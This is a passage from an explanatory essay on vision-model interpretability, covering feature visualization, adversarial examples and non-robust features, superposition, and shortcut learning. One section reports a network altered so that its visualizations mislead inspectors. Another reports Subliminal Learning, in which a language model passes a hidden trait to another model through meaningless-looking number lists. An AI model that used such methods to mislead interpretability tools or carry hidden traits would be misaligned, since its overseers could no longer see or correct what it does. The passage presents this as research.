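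Olah and colleagues also changed the search by adjusting the strengths of the waves that make up an image instead of its individual pixels, scaling the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy. In principle, this doesn't change which images score highest. But there are many local peaks, and the path the search takes can determine which one it reaches. They couldn't determine whether this step also acted as a constraint, although it did seem to reduce the fine patterns when they turned off the other techniques.

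Even a natural-looking image can mislead by showing only some of what a unit responds to. One unit's image suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several images that were made to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and color also activated the unit. Images generated for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. The unit did respond to all three, although the mixture looks like a failure of the tool.

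### Where the checkerboards came from

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the fine checkerboard texture in generated images to deconvolution, the operation that many generators use to enlarge an image. Each point in the small image adds a patch of values to the larger one, and the patches may overlap unevenly.

In one dimension, if each point covers three positions and successive points start two positions apart, the first covers positions 1 to 3, the second 3 to 5, and the third 5 to 7. Away from the ends, odd positions receive two contributions and even positions receive one. In two dimensions the patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. The overlap is uneven whenever the patch width (here three) isn't divisible by the spacing (here two).

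A network could in theory learn weights that cancel the imbalance, but this is difficult in practice. Even when the patches overlap evenly, networks often learn weights that produce similar textures.

Odena and colleagues then replaced deconvolution with a plain enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the images had textures that repeated every two and every four pixels. With deconvolution in only the last layer, the four-pixel texture disappeared, and without any deconvolution, both textures disappeared. Untrained generators with random weights also produced the textures. These results are strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the explanation predicted which change would remove which pattern.

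The same arithmetic affects feature visualization. Backpropagating through a convolution performs a deconvolution, so layers that skip positions leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Randomly shifting the image at every step helps because the patterns land in different places and partly cancel.

Like the speckle from max-pooling, this checkerboard reflects real differences in how sensitive the network is to neighboring pixels, so it is closer to a processing artifact than to a fault of the visualization method. Odena and colleagues speculated that this uneven sensitivity might make networks easier to fool, but didn't test this.

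### A prior that anyone can inspect

By 2023 the 2017 recipe was failing on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the images it produced for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency energy than real photographs do. Their method, MACO, prevents this.

Any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of natural photographs and lets the search change only the phases. If r is the list of average magnitudes, φ the phases and F⁻¹ the operation that adds the waves up, the image is

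x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)).

Fel and colleagues chose this split because people recognize objects mainly by phase. The assumption is also easy to examine because all of it is in r, whereas a learned generator's assumptions are spread over the weights of another network.

Other classifiers recognized MACO's images more often than those made with the 2017 method. ConvNeXt, for example, gave the intended label to 96% of MACO's images for one vision transformer, compared with 52% of the older method's. In one study, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to pick the one that the network would favor. MACO's images helped them significantly more than the older ones, which were not significantly better than no images.

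Looking natural and activating the network strongly are different goals, though. When Fel and colleagues removed two other parts of MACO, the random crops and the added noise, the average class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the images became less like real ones. They concede that images may need to depart from the natural spectrum to show what a network relies on, including spurious cues. MACO can't produce an image with an unusual amount of fine texture, even if a unit responds to it, and experiments on the data are needed to find out whether networks rely on such texture.

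### Whether the pictures describe the model

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a feature visualization can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They gave a network a detector that could tell photographs from synthetic images 99.49% of the time. They also added a unit that copied the network's feather unit when the detector classified an image as a photograph, and copied the network's donut unit otherwise. Visualizing the new unit produced a donut, although in photographs it responded only to feathers. Scrambling the visualizations of an entire layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

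The researchers' second trick needed no detector. Visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so they added components that activate only above the level photographs reach. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These networks had been deliberately altered, so the result shows only what is possible. For an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations produced by a class's visualization with those produced by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers in Inception-V1, an older image classifier, the visualizations scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic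 cat were about as similar to those for a real cat as the activations for a pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

They also proved that we can usually infer little about the rest of a function from where it reaches its highest and lowest values. Between 0 and 1, for example, the functions x and x¹⁰ both rise from 0 to 1, so they have the same minimum and maximum. But at x = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. The proof covers neural networks in general, and it shows that we have no guarantee of predicting even whether a new input's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

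Experiments with people suggest that synthesized images carry some information despite the lack of a guarantee. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants synthetic images for a unit in a network and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw strongly activating photographs instead, they were right 92% of the time and answered faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing units that looked especially interpretable made no significant difference.

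Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by using photographs from the two extremes of activation. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. Natural images were again more helpful than synthetic ones. For two of the models, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by drawing the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Performance fell close to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with natural ones, so part of the problem is that people learn little about a unit's usual behavior from extreme examples of any kind.

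Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization for exploration rather than confirmation, and running their similarity check on every new method. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. This discourages endless repetition, but it also pushes the image toward passing the similarity check, so the check may be hard to apply to their method. Using photographs also brings back the problem of irrelevant content, since grass may be common in the reference pictures for a beak unit. Görgün and colleagues address this by weighting activations with an attribution method, so any error in the attribution can appear in the image.

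### Images that only one network recognizes

All of these constraints make it harder to see how strange the unconstrained images are. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) deliberately left the constraints out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a particular photograph, rather than looking for extreme activations. Such an image is called a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

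The two-pixel network from the discussion of attribution maps also has metamers. When p = 4 and q = 1, unit A (p − 2q) is at 2 and unit B (q − 3) is off. The image p = 2, q = 0 produces the same activations, so later layers respond identically to both images.

Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten standard vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People recognized metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. With metamers from the last layers, people performed near chance and many images looked like noise, but the networks still assigned the original label. The same happened with spoken words in audio networks and with images in vision networks trained without labels. A smoothness penalty made the images somewhat more recognizable, but still far less so than photographs.

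The researchers then gave each network's metamers to other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across models and layers, other networks largely recognized the same metamers that people did. This suggests that much of what makes the images strange is specific to the individual network. If the noise-like images contained a pattern that any good classifier learns but people cannot see, other classifiers should have recognized them.

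The strangeness does come from the network, which treats the noise and the photograph as equivalent. But a metamer shows what the network ignores, not that it uses an unfamiliar concept. Agreement between networks wouldn't establish that either, since networks with the same kind of layers can share an artifact.

Some of this strangeness is avoidable. Adversarial training, which means training a network on images altered to fool it, made metamers more recognizable to people and to other networks, while training with random alterations of the same size did not. Zimmermann and colleagues found that feature visualizations were more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one. Feather and colleagues also got more recognizable metamers from middle layers by smoothing the signal before the network reduced its resolution. A second modified network was just as hard to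 fool, but its metamers were much less recognizable, so resistance to attack alone doesn't explain the improvement.

People might also have private blind spots, but nobody can currently test for them by the same method because it requires access to every activation. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) tested people directly by altering photographs along directions taken from an adversarially trained network and measuring how large a change could be before people noticed it. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early features than to those based on its late ones, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as worse alignment in early processing. Feather and colleagues found the largest mismatch in late layers, but their participants had to name an object, whereas Kamao's had to notice any difference in appearance.

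## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Natural-looking visualizations hide something important if classifiers use fine, noise-like patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on photographs whose labels looked wrong, and the networks still learned to classify ordinary photographs correctly. They concluded that standard image collections contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label well.

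### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover the case of two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled so that over the whole dataset its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives when an attacker may add to each image the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

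E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but does not meet the second for any γ ≥ 0. The definition depends on human perception only through the choice of Δ, which researchers usually limit to changes too small for people to notice. Ordinary training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

An example that uses two numbers instead of an image shows how this affects an explanation. In class +1, the first number averages 1 and the second averages 0.1. In class −1, the averages are −1 and −0.1. Within each class, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The second number barely varies compared with the first.

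For data like these, the best linear rule weights each number by its average divided by its variance. That gives 1/1² = 1 for the first and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for the second, so the rule predicts class +1 whenever x₁ + 40x₂ is positive. It is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% using only the large number and 97.7% using only the tiny one.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what the second definition comes to for linear features. If f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x, the attacker does best by pushing x straight against a. With a total change of length ε, the correlation that survives is

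E[y · f(x)] − ε|a|/s.

At ε = 0.2, an attack lowers the large number's usefulness from 0.71 to 0.57. The tiny number starts higher, at 0.89, but falls to −0.89, so it now points to the wrong class. Shifting the tiny number by 0.2 against the true class cuts the full rule's accuracy from 98.7% to about 9%, while the same shift in the large number leaves it at 98.4%.

The gradient of the rule's score is (1, 40) for every input. An attribution map of it would show one bright dot where a viewer sees nothing. The map would be correct, and anyone who dismissed the dot as noise would wrongly conclude that the rule depends mainly on the large number.

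### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether real photographs contain features like the tiny number, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. They then picked a target class for each training image and adjusted its pixels in 100 small steps until the classifier assigned the image to that class. They limited the total change to a length of 0.5 with pixel values running from 0 to 1, or roughly 2 brightness levels out of 255 for a typical color value. They put the altered images in a new training set, each labeled with its target class. Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on that set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

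They made two versions. In the first, they drew the targets at random, so an image's visible content had almost no relation to its label. In the second, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". The second version is the stricter test because the visible content does predict the label, but a network that learned to call cat-shaped things deer would fail on ordinary photographs.

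| Training images | Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 |
| Altered to fool an ordinary classifier, random targets | 63.3 |
| Altered to fool an ordinary classifier, fixed targets | 43.7 |
| Altered to fool an adversarially trained classifier, random targets | 25.2 |
| Altered to fool an adversarially trained classifier, fixed targets | 5.8 |

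Guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, random targets gave 87.9% and fixed targets 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

The last row of the table is a control. Small changes rarely fool an adversarially trained classifier, so attacking one adds little of the target class to the image. The network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the true labels but 65.5% when Ilyas and colleagues counted the next class in the list as correct, so it had learned the visible pattern, as a person would from the same labels. The network trained on attacks against the ordinary classifier scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the next class. The visible and invisible patterns in its training images implied different labels for ordinary photographs, and its answers matched the invisible pattern more often.

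Another construction does the opposite and tries to remove the non-robust features. The researchers adjusted a random training image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to another image, x. They gave the result x's label. Whatever remained of the starting image had no relation to that label, so only the features that the adversarially trained network used should have been informative. A network given only ordinary training on these images classified 85.4% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could make changes of length 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. When the researchers built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the figures were 87.7% and 0.8%.

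So changing only the data changed how easily an attacker could fool the network. This is evidence that the weakness does not lie entirely in the training method or the architecture, although 48.2% is far below the 82.5% that adversarial training achieved.

### The argument about explanations

Ilyas and colleagues drew a conclusion about interpretability that is stronger than anything their accuracy figures show directly. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

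1. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.
2. Standard image collections contain predictive patterns that people cannot see.
3. Networks trained on these collections come to depend on such patterns.
4. A faithful explanation has to show what the network depends on.
5. An explanation that shows these patterns will not be meaningful to people.

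So no explanation of a network that uses such patterns can be both meaningful to humans and faithful to the network. Ilyas and colleagues add that tools with built-in priors, such as SmoothGrad and feature visualization, hide features the model relies on. In their view, researchers who want legible explanations need to change how they train the model.

The experiments mainly address the middle of this argument. An attack finds directions to which the classifier's score is sensitive, and the second network shows that those directions also help classify unaltered photographs. If a pattern has both properties, the classifier probably uses it. It is harder to determine how much the classifier uses such patterns. The 43.7% measures what a new network can learn from the altered images, not the share of the original network's accuracy that comes from invisible patterns.

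I think the last premise is the weakest. A feature is non-robust if a small change can reverse it, but a feature can be tiny without being hard to understand. People may still be able to measure and describe a feature they can't see unaided. In the two-number example, they would never notice the second number in a picture, but "slightly above zero in one class and slightly below in the other" explains it completely.

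The criticism of priors also needs to be checked for each tool. SmoothGrad would return (1, 40) in the example, because the slope is the same everywhere and averaging doesn't change it. SmoothGrad removes slopes that fluctuate, and the slope for a non-robust feature need not fluctuate. The criticism applies better to a penalty on high frequencies, as the example with coarse and fine stripes showed.

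### What the 2019 discussion established

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper and published their experiments with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commentators who were skeptical at first, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently replicated the mislabeled-image experiments. None of the replication attempts failed, so the disagreement was about what the results meant.

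Goh suspected that the altered images might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random targets, half of the images labeled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them before the attack. The attack moves all of them toward "cat", which raises the average to 0.1. A network can learn from that small difference and do well on real cats, where the feature is 1. This cannot happen with fixed targets. The images labeled "cat" then all show dogs, and the attack only moves the feature from −1 to −0.9.

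*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random targets, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with 88%, but that seems to be the original paper's ImageNet result, and the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The leak could therefore account for a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests, and he considered 23.5% a weak lower bound. With fixed targets, the classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so Goh found no leak there. This makes the 43.7% result for fixed targets the more reliable one.

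#### Bugs that look the same

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some successful attacks contain nothing that another network can learn from. He altered each image so that one network would assign it to the target class while ten other networks, trained separately on the same data, still assigned it to the correct class. This kept the attacks from relying on anything the networks had in common. The attacks fooled the intended network 99.3% of the time but led a newly trained network to the same target only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the standard attack.

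Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of image. A network trained on standard attacks had 33.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs. A network trained on his attacks had 2.8%, and instead learned to predict the shifted labels from the visible content, with 70.8% accuracy. To a person, both sets of altered images look like mislabeled photographs.

He also built a problem in which the data have no vulnerable direction. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But after he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorized the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier, so the fragility came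 from memorizing the wrong labels.

The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all. Fixing bugs in the models would therefore not eliminate the problem, they argued. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks do not transfer to other networks and that other networks learn nothing from them, which supports their view that attacks transfer when networks have learned the same features.

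Both sides can be right, which complicates interpretability. A standard attack first moves in the direction of the gradient, so if attacks mix patterns that many networks share with quirks of a single network, the speckle in a gradient map may mix them too. We can't tell the two apart by looking at the map. One possible check, based on Nakkiran's method, is to test whether other networks respond to the same pattern.

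#### Learning from a model's mistakes

Eric Wallace objected that the second network might be learning from the first network rather than from the data. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, without altering the images. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

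In a further experiment, Wallace used a handwritten-digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8", and trained a new network on those labels. The new network read digits with 91% accuracy, although it had never seen one during training. He described all of these results, including the original ones, as distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs so that it picks up what the other has learned.

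Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this description but denied that it hurt their case. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network could learn the same association from that mistake. But the association helps on the test set only because green backgrounds are correlated with frogs in the photographs. If the first network's invisible patterns had been useless, distilling them would have produced a useless classifier, as happened with Nakkiran's images.

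This reply counts against the idea that the patterns are meaningless, but I don't think it settles where they come from. An artifact can also predict well, as the Gibbs overshoot does when it marks the position of a jump, and networks that process images in similar ways might all produce the same one. The experiments show that the patterns are predictive and hard to see, but they don't answer Buckner's question of whether the patterns belong to the photographs or arise in the processing.

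Later work on language models found a hidden signal in distillation that does belong to a particular model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. Another copy of the original model became fonder of owls after training on those lists, although they contained no reference to owls. The effect largely disappeared when the second model was built from a different starting model. They also proved that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the first model's outputs cannot move the second away from the first.

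In the image experiments, the second network started from fresh random weights, and Ilyas and colleagues got the fixed-target result with five different architectures. The patterns in the altered photographs must therefore carry something that unrelated networks can use. The numbers in the owl experiment look just as meaningless, but what they transmit depends on the model trained on them having nearly the same weights as the model that generated them. Searching the lists for a hidden reference to owls would therefore probably turn up nothing.

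### Ensembles, containments and grue

Goh looked for an example of a non-robust feature in the simplest setting he could find, linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He took the main directions in which the images vary and plotted how useful and how robust each one was. High-frequency directions were less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly useful but non-robust. However, he found two ways to build such features by combining directions.

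An ensemble adds up many weak features. For example, 400 independent measurements might each average 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them gives the right class 54% of the time, but their sum is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.2 against the true class, the accuracy of the sum drops to 2.3%. An explanation of this classifier would be a faint pattern spread over all 400 measurements, with no part that means much alone.

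The other kind, a containment, mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture predicts the label because of the useful feature, and an attacker can reverse it through the fragile one. It meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature without revealing anything new about the data, which Goh regarded as a flaw in the definition. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but argued that containments can't explain the fixed-target result. An attack would reverse only the useless feature, so the new network would learn to connect the useful one with the wrong class and would fail on ordinary photographs.

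Buckner compares containments to "grue", a property invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two make different predictions about emeralds after t. Goodman challenged philosophers to explain why science should investigate green and ignore grue, and he thought the answer lay mostly in which words people were already used to. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that are worth tracking.

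Buckner doesn't reject all non-robust features just because evolution didn't prepare people to notice them. Quine expected mature sciences to outgrow the everyday sense of similarity. Buckner would discard containments, because a cleaner feature predicts at least as well, but he thinks science might want to keep ensembles.

Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because any dataset would have non-robust features under it. For every robust feature, he notes, there is a non-robust one that gives the same value on all natural images and differs only on altered ones. Nobody can tell the two apart using natural images alone, just as nobody can tell green from grue using the emeralds examined so far. The comparison is imperfect because, although nobody can examine an emerald from after t, a researcher can alter an image today and see which of the two features the network follows.

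### Are the patterns really in the data?

One way to test whether a pattern is a general property of photographs is to check whether it is still useful to networks trained in a different way. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, did this with three methods that learn from images without labels. One teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same image, another to fill in missing patches, and the third to remove added noise. Li and colleagues trained networks on images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then used a simple linear classifier to measure how well the learned activations predicted the class.

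Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary images, and reported the worst ratio across the three methods and labeled training. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method and are not truly useful.

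This limits the original claim, because it shows that the patterns are less universal than transfer between labeled-image classifiers had suggested. But it doesn't show that they are absent from the data. Suppose a method had to compress each input in the two-number example into one number and then reconstruct the input as accurately as possible. It would keep the large number and discard the tiny one, even though the tiny one predicts the class with 97.7% accuracy. Preserving a faint pattern that only matters for the label would likewise do little to help a method fill in missing patches.

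Li and colleagues also found that networks trained without labels on the supposedly robust images had almost no resistance to a stronger attack. Cleaning the data this way apparently doesn't protect networks under every training method, and they suggest that both the data and the model contribute to the weakness.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) asked instead whether the invisible patterns are separate from the visible ones. A non-robust feature could respond to an oddity of the dataset unrelated to the animal in the picture, or to a small part of something people do recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They trained networks on the mislabeled, altered images, so that the networks had to rely on non-robust features, and tested them on images built to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the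 networks should have done no better than chance.

With random targets, the networks scored 21% to 23% on the CIFAR-10 versions of this test, where chance is 10%. Goh's leak could explain some of that, so the fixed-target networks are again the better evidence. They scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on a nine-class ImageNet test, where chance is 11%. These margins are small, particularly on CIFAR-10, but the visible features in the fixed-target training set push a network toward wrong answers, so without any overlap it should have scored below chance.

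At least some non-robust features therefore seem to be pieces of ordinary things, which weakens the premise that showing them to people would be pointless. Among the five possible causes, they would count as misread mechanisms rather than unfamiliar cognition. We can't tell from the experiment what proportion of the patterns are like this.

People can also make some sense of images that fool networks. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people such images and asked them to pick, from a list, the label they thought a computer had given. Their accuracy was well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks may judge resemblance much as people do but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is, whereas people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without mistaking it for one. However, choosing from a list is much easier than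 naming an image unprompted. The result is also most relevant to nonsense images and other visible patterns, and offers little help with changes people can't see, such as a change of two brightness levels.

### Interference between features

A more recent explanation locates part of the strangeness in how networks store what they learn. A layer with a few hundred activations may represent thousands of features by giving each one a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, the network reads feature j as

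aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ).

This sum is called interference, and it stays small on natural images because few features are active at once. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target appears to rise by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the target itself has not changed.

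Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks that passed many classes through a narrow layer. The best attack they calculated from the overlaps between feature directions pointed in nearly the same direction as the attack found by a standard search, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The share of attacks that transferred between separate networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though networks can be vulnerable without it.

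Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy models, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They had no direct measure of superposition in ResNet18, a real classifier, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. As they had predicted, the error was lower for adversarially trained versions. Attacked images also activated 2.8 times as many latents as clean ones in the last stage of the network.

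They also explain the mislabeled-image experiment. A new network can learn from the altered images because the attack activates combinations of useful features, and these combinations look like noise because the features are related only by their overlapping directions. If so, a strange pattern could be a jumble of ordinary features, and the jumbling would be a processing artifact of the network's compression.

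The evidence for large networks is still indirect. Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its vulnerability changed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that Stevinson and colleagues' analysis of deeper networks measures overlap between class directions in the final layer but does not recover the features in earlier layers.

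### Why adversarial training makes gradients legible

Adversarially trained networks have gradient maps that look much more like the objects in the photographs than those of ordinarily trained networks. The two-number example shows why. The ordinary rule has weights of 1 and 40, so its gradient is almost perpendicular (83 degrees) to the line between the two class averages, which is the difference a person would point to.

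Now suppose we train a linear rule to be as accurate as possible when an attacker can shift every input by up to 0.2. Weight on the tiny number now reduces accuracy under attack, since the attacker can reverse that number. The best weights are about 1 and 0.57, and the gradient is only 24 degrees from the line between the averages. The new rule is right 85.5% of the time on untouched inputs and 79.6% under attack, compared with 98.7% and 9% for the ordinary rule. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for bell-curve data in any number of dimensions. In the worst case over possible class averages, the robust classifier's gradient aligns better with the line between them than the ordinary classifier's does.

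The attribution method in this example is the same in both cases, and it computes the slopes correctly each time. The map became legible because the classifier stopped relying on the number that people can't see, and it lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy on untouched inputs in the process. On CIFAR-10 the drop was smaller, from 95.3% to 90.8%.

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior on what the model learns, and people choose that prior when they decide which changes the attacker may make. The clean map describes only the retrained network. A hospital that runs an ordinary classifier can't learn which features that classifier relies on by examining an adversarially trained version, because the two may use different features to reach the same diagnosis.

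## Shortcuts that look like nonsense until someone names the cue

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on patterns that a tiny change can reverse. It does not discourage relying on the grass under a cow, which is too large and visible for a tiny change to erase. A network that has learned to detect grass will label most photographs of cows correctly but fail when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

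"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the arrangement changed, it did no better than guessing.

At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by the shape, go by the corner, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on those pictures, so the training data can't favor the rule people intended. A test set from the same source can't distinguish the rules either. Which rule the network learns depends on other things, such as its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have used the corner rule.

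A non-robust feature fails when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the image, whereas a shortcut fails when the setting changes. Grass is a shortcut that survives small changes. The faint texture of a dog's nose may be easy to reverse with a small change, but it could still predict "dog" in photographs from anywhere.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colors, although rats have poor color vision. The rats were smelling the paint. They argue that machine learning researchers should never credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. The same caution applies to crediting a model with unfamiliar cognition.

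### Fragments that keep their label

It is often unclear whether a strange explanation shows a shortcut. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest part of a photograph that a classifier would still label confidently. They blanked out one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence least. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 photograph, which look to a person like scattered colored dots.

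These are the results for ResNet18, one of three kinds of network they tested:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | Whole photographs | 95.2 |
| Whole photographs | 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8 |
| Whole photographs | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1 |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 95.0 |
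| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 51.3 |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the fragments than about the whole photographs. Four people who tried to label 100 of the fragments were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

As with any test that removes pixels, the inputs may be too unfamiliar to the network, which in this case was never trained on images that were 95% blank. The search could also choose among about 10⁸⁷ ways to keep 51 of 1,024 pixels. It tries only a tiny fraction of them, but it favors those that keep the confidence high, which makes it somewhat like an adversarial attack that can only delete pixels. The fragments might therefore be a product of the search and have little to do with how the network classifies whole photographs.

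The fourth row of the table gives Carter and colleagues' answer. Like Hooker and colleagues in their benchmark, they trained new networks on the altered images. Accuracy hardly fell, so they conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns from the dataset.

This control has a gap, because the original network chose the pixels. Suppose the search tended to keep pixels near the top for airplanes and near the bottom for frogs. A new network could then learn the label from the pixels' positions, even if their colors were useless. As a precaution, Carter and colleagues had the search preserve the class the network predicted rather than the true class. But the prediction is right about 95% of the time, so the positions could still reveal most of the labels. Randomly chosen pixels can't leak the label this way, so 51.3%, still about five times the accuracy of guessing, is the safer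 estimate of how well a network can classify images from a twentieth of their pixels.

Other networks mostly failed to recognize the fragments. A second ResNet18, trained on the same whole photographs, labeled only 25.8% of the first network's fragments correctly. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns are enough to classify CIFAR-10 and that each network relies on its own. But accuracy would be similarly low if the fragments were quirks of one network, like the attacks Nakkiran built to fool a single classifier.

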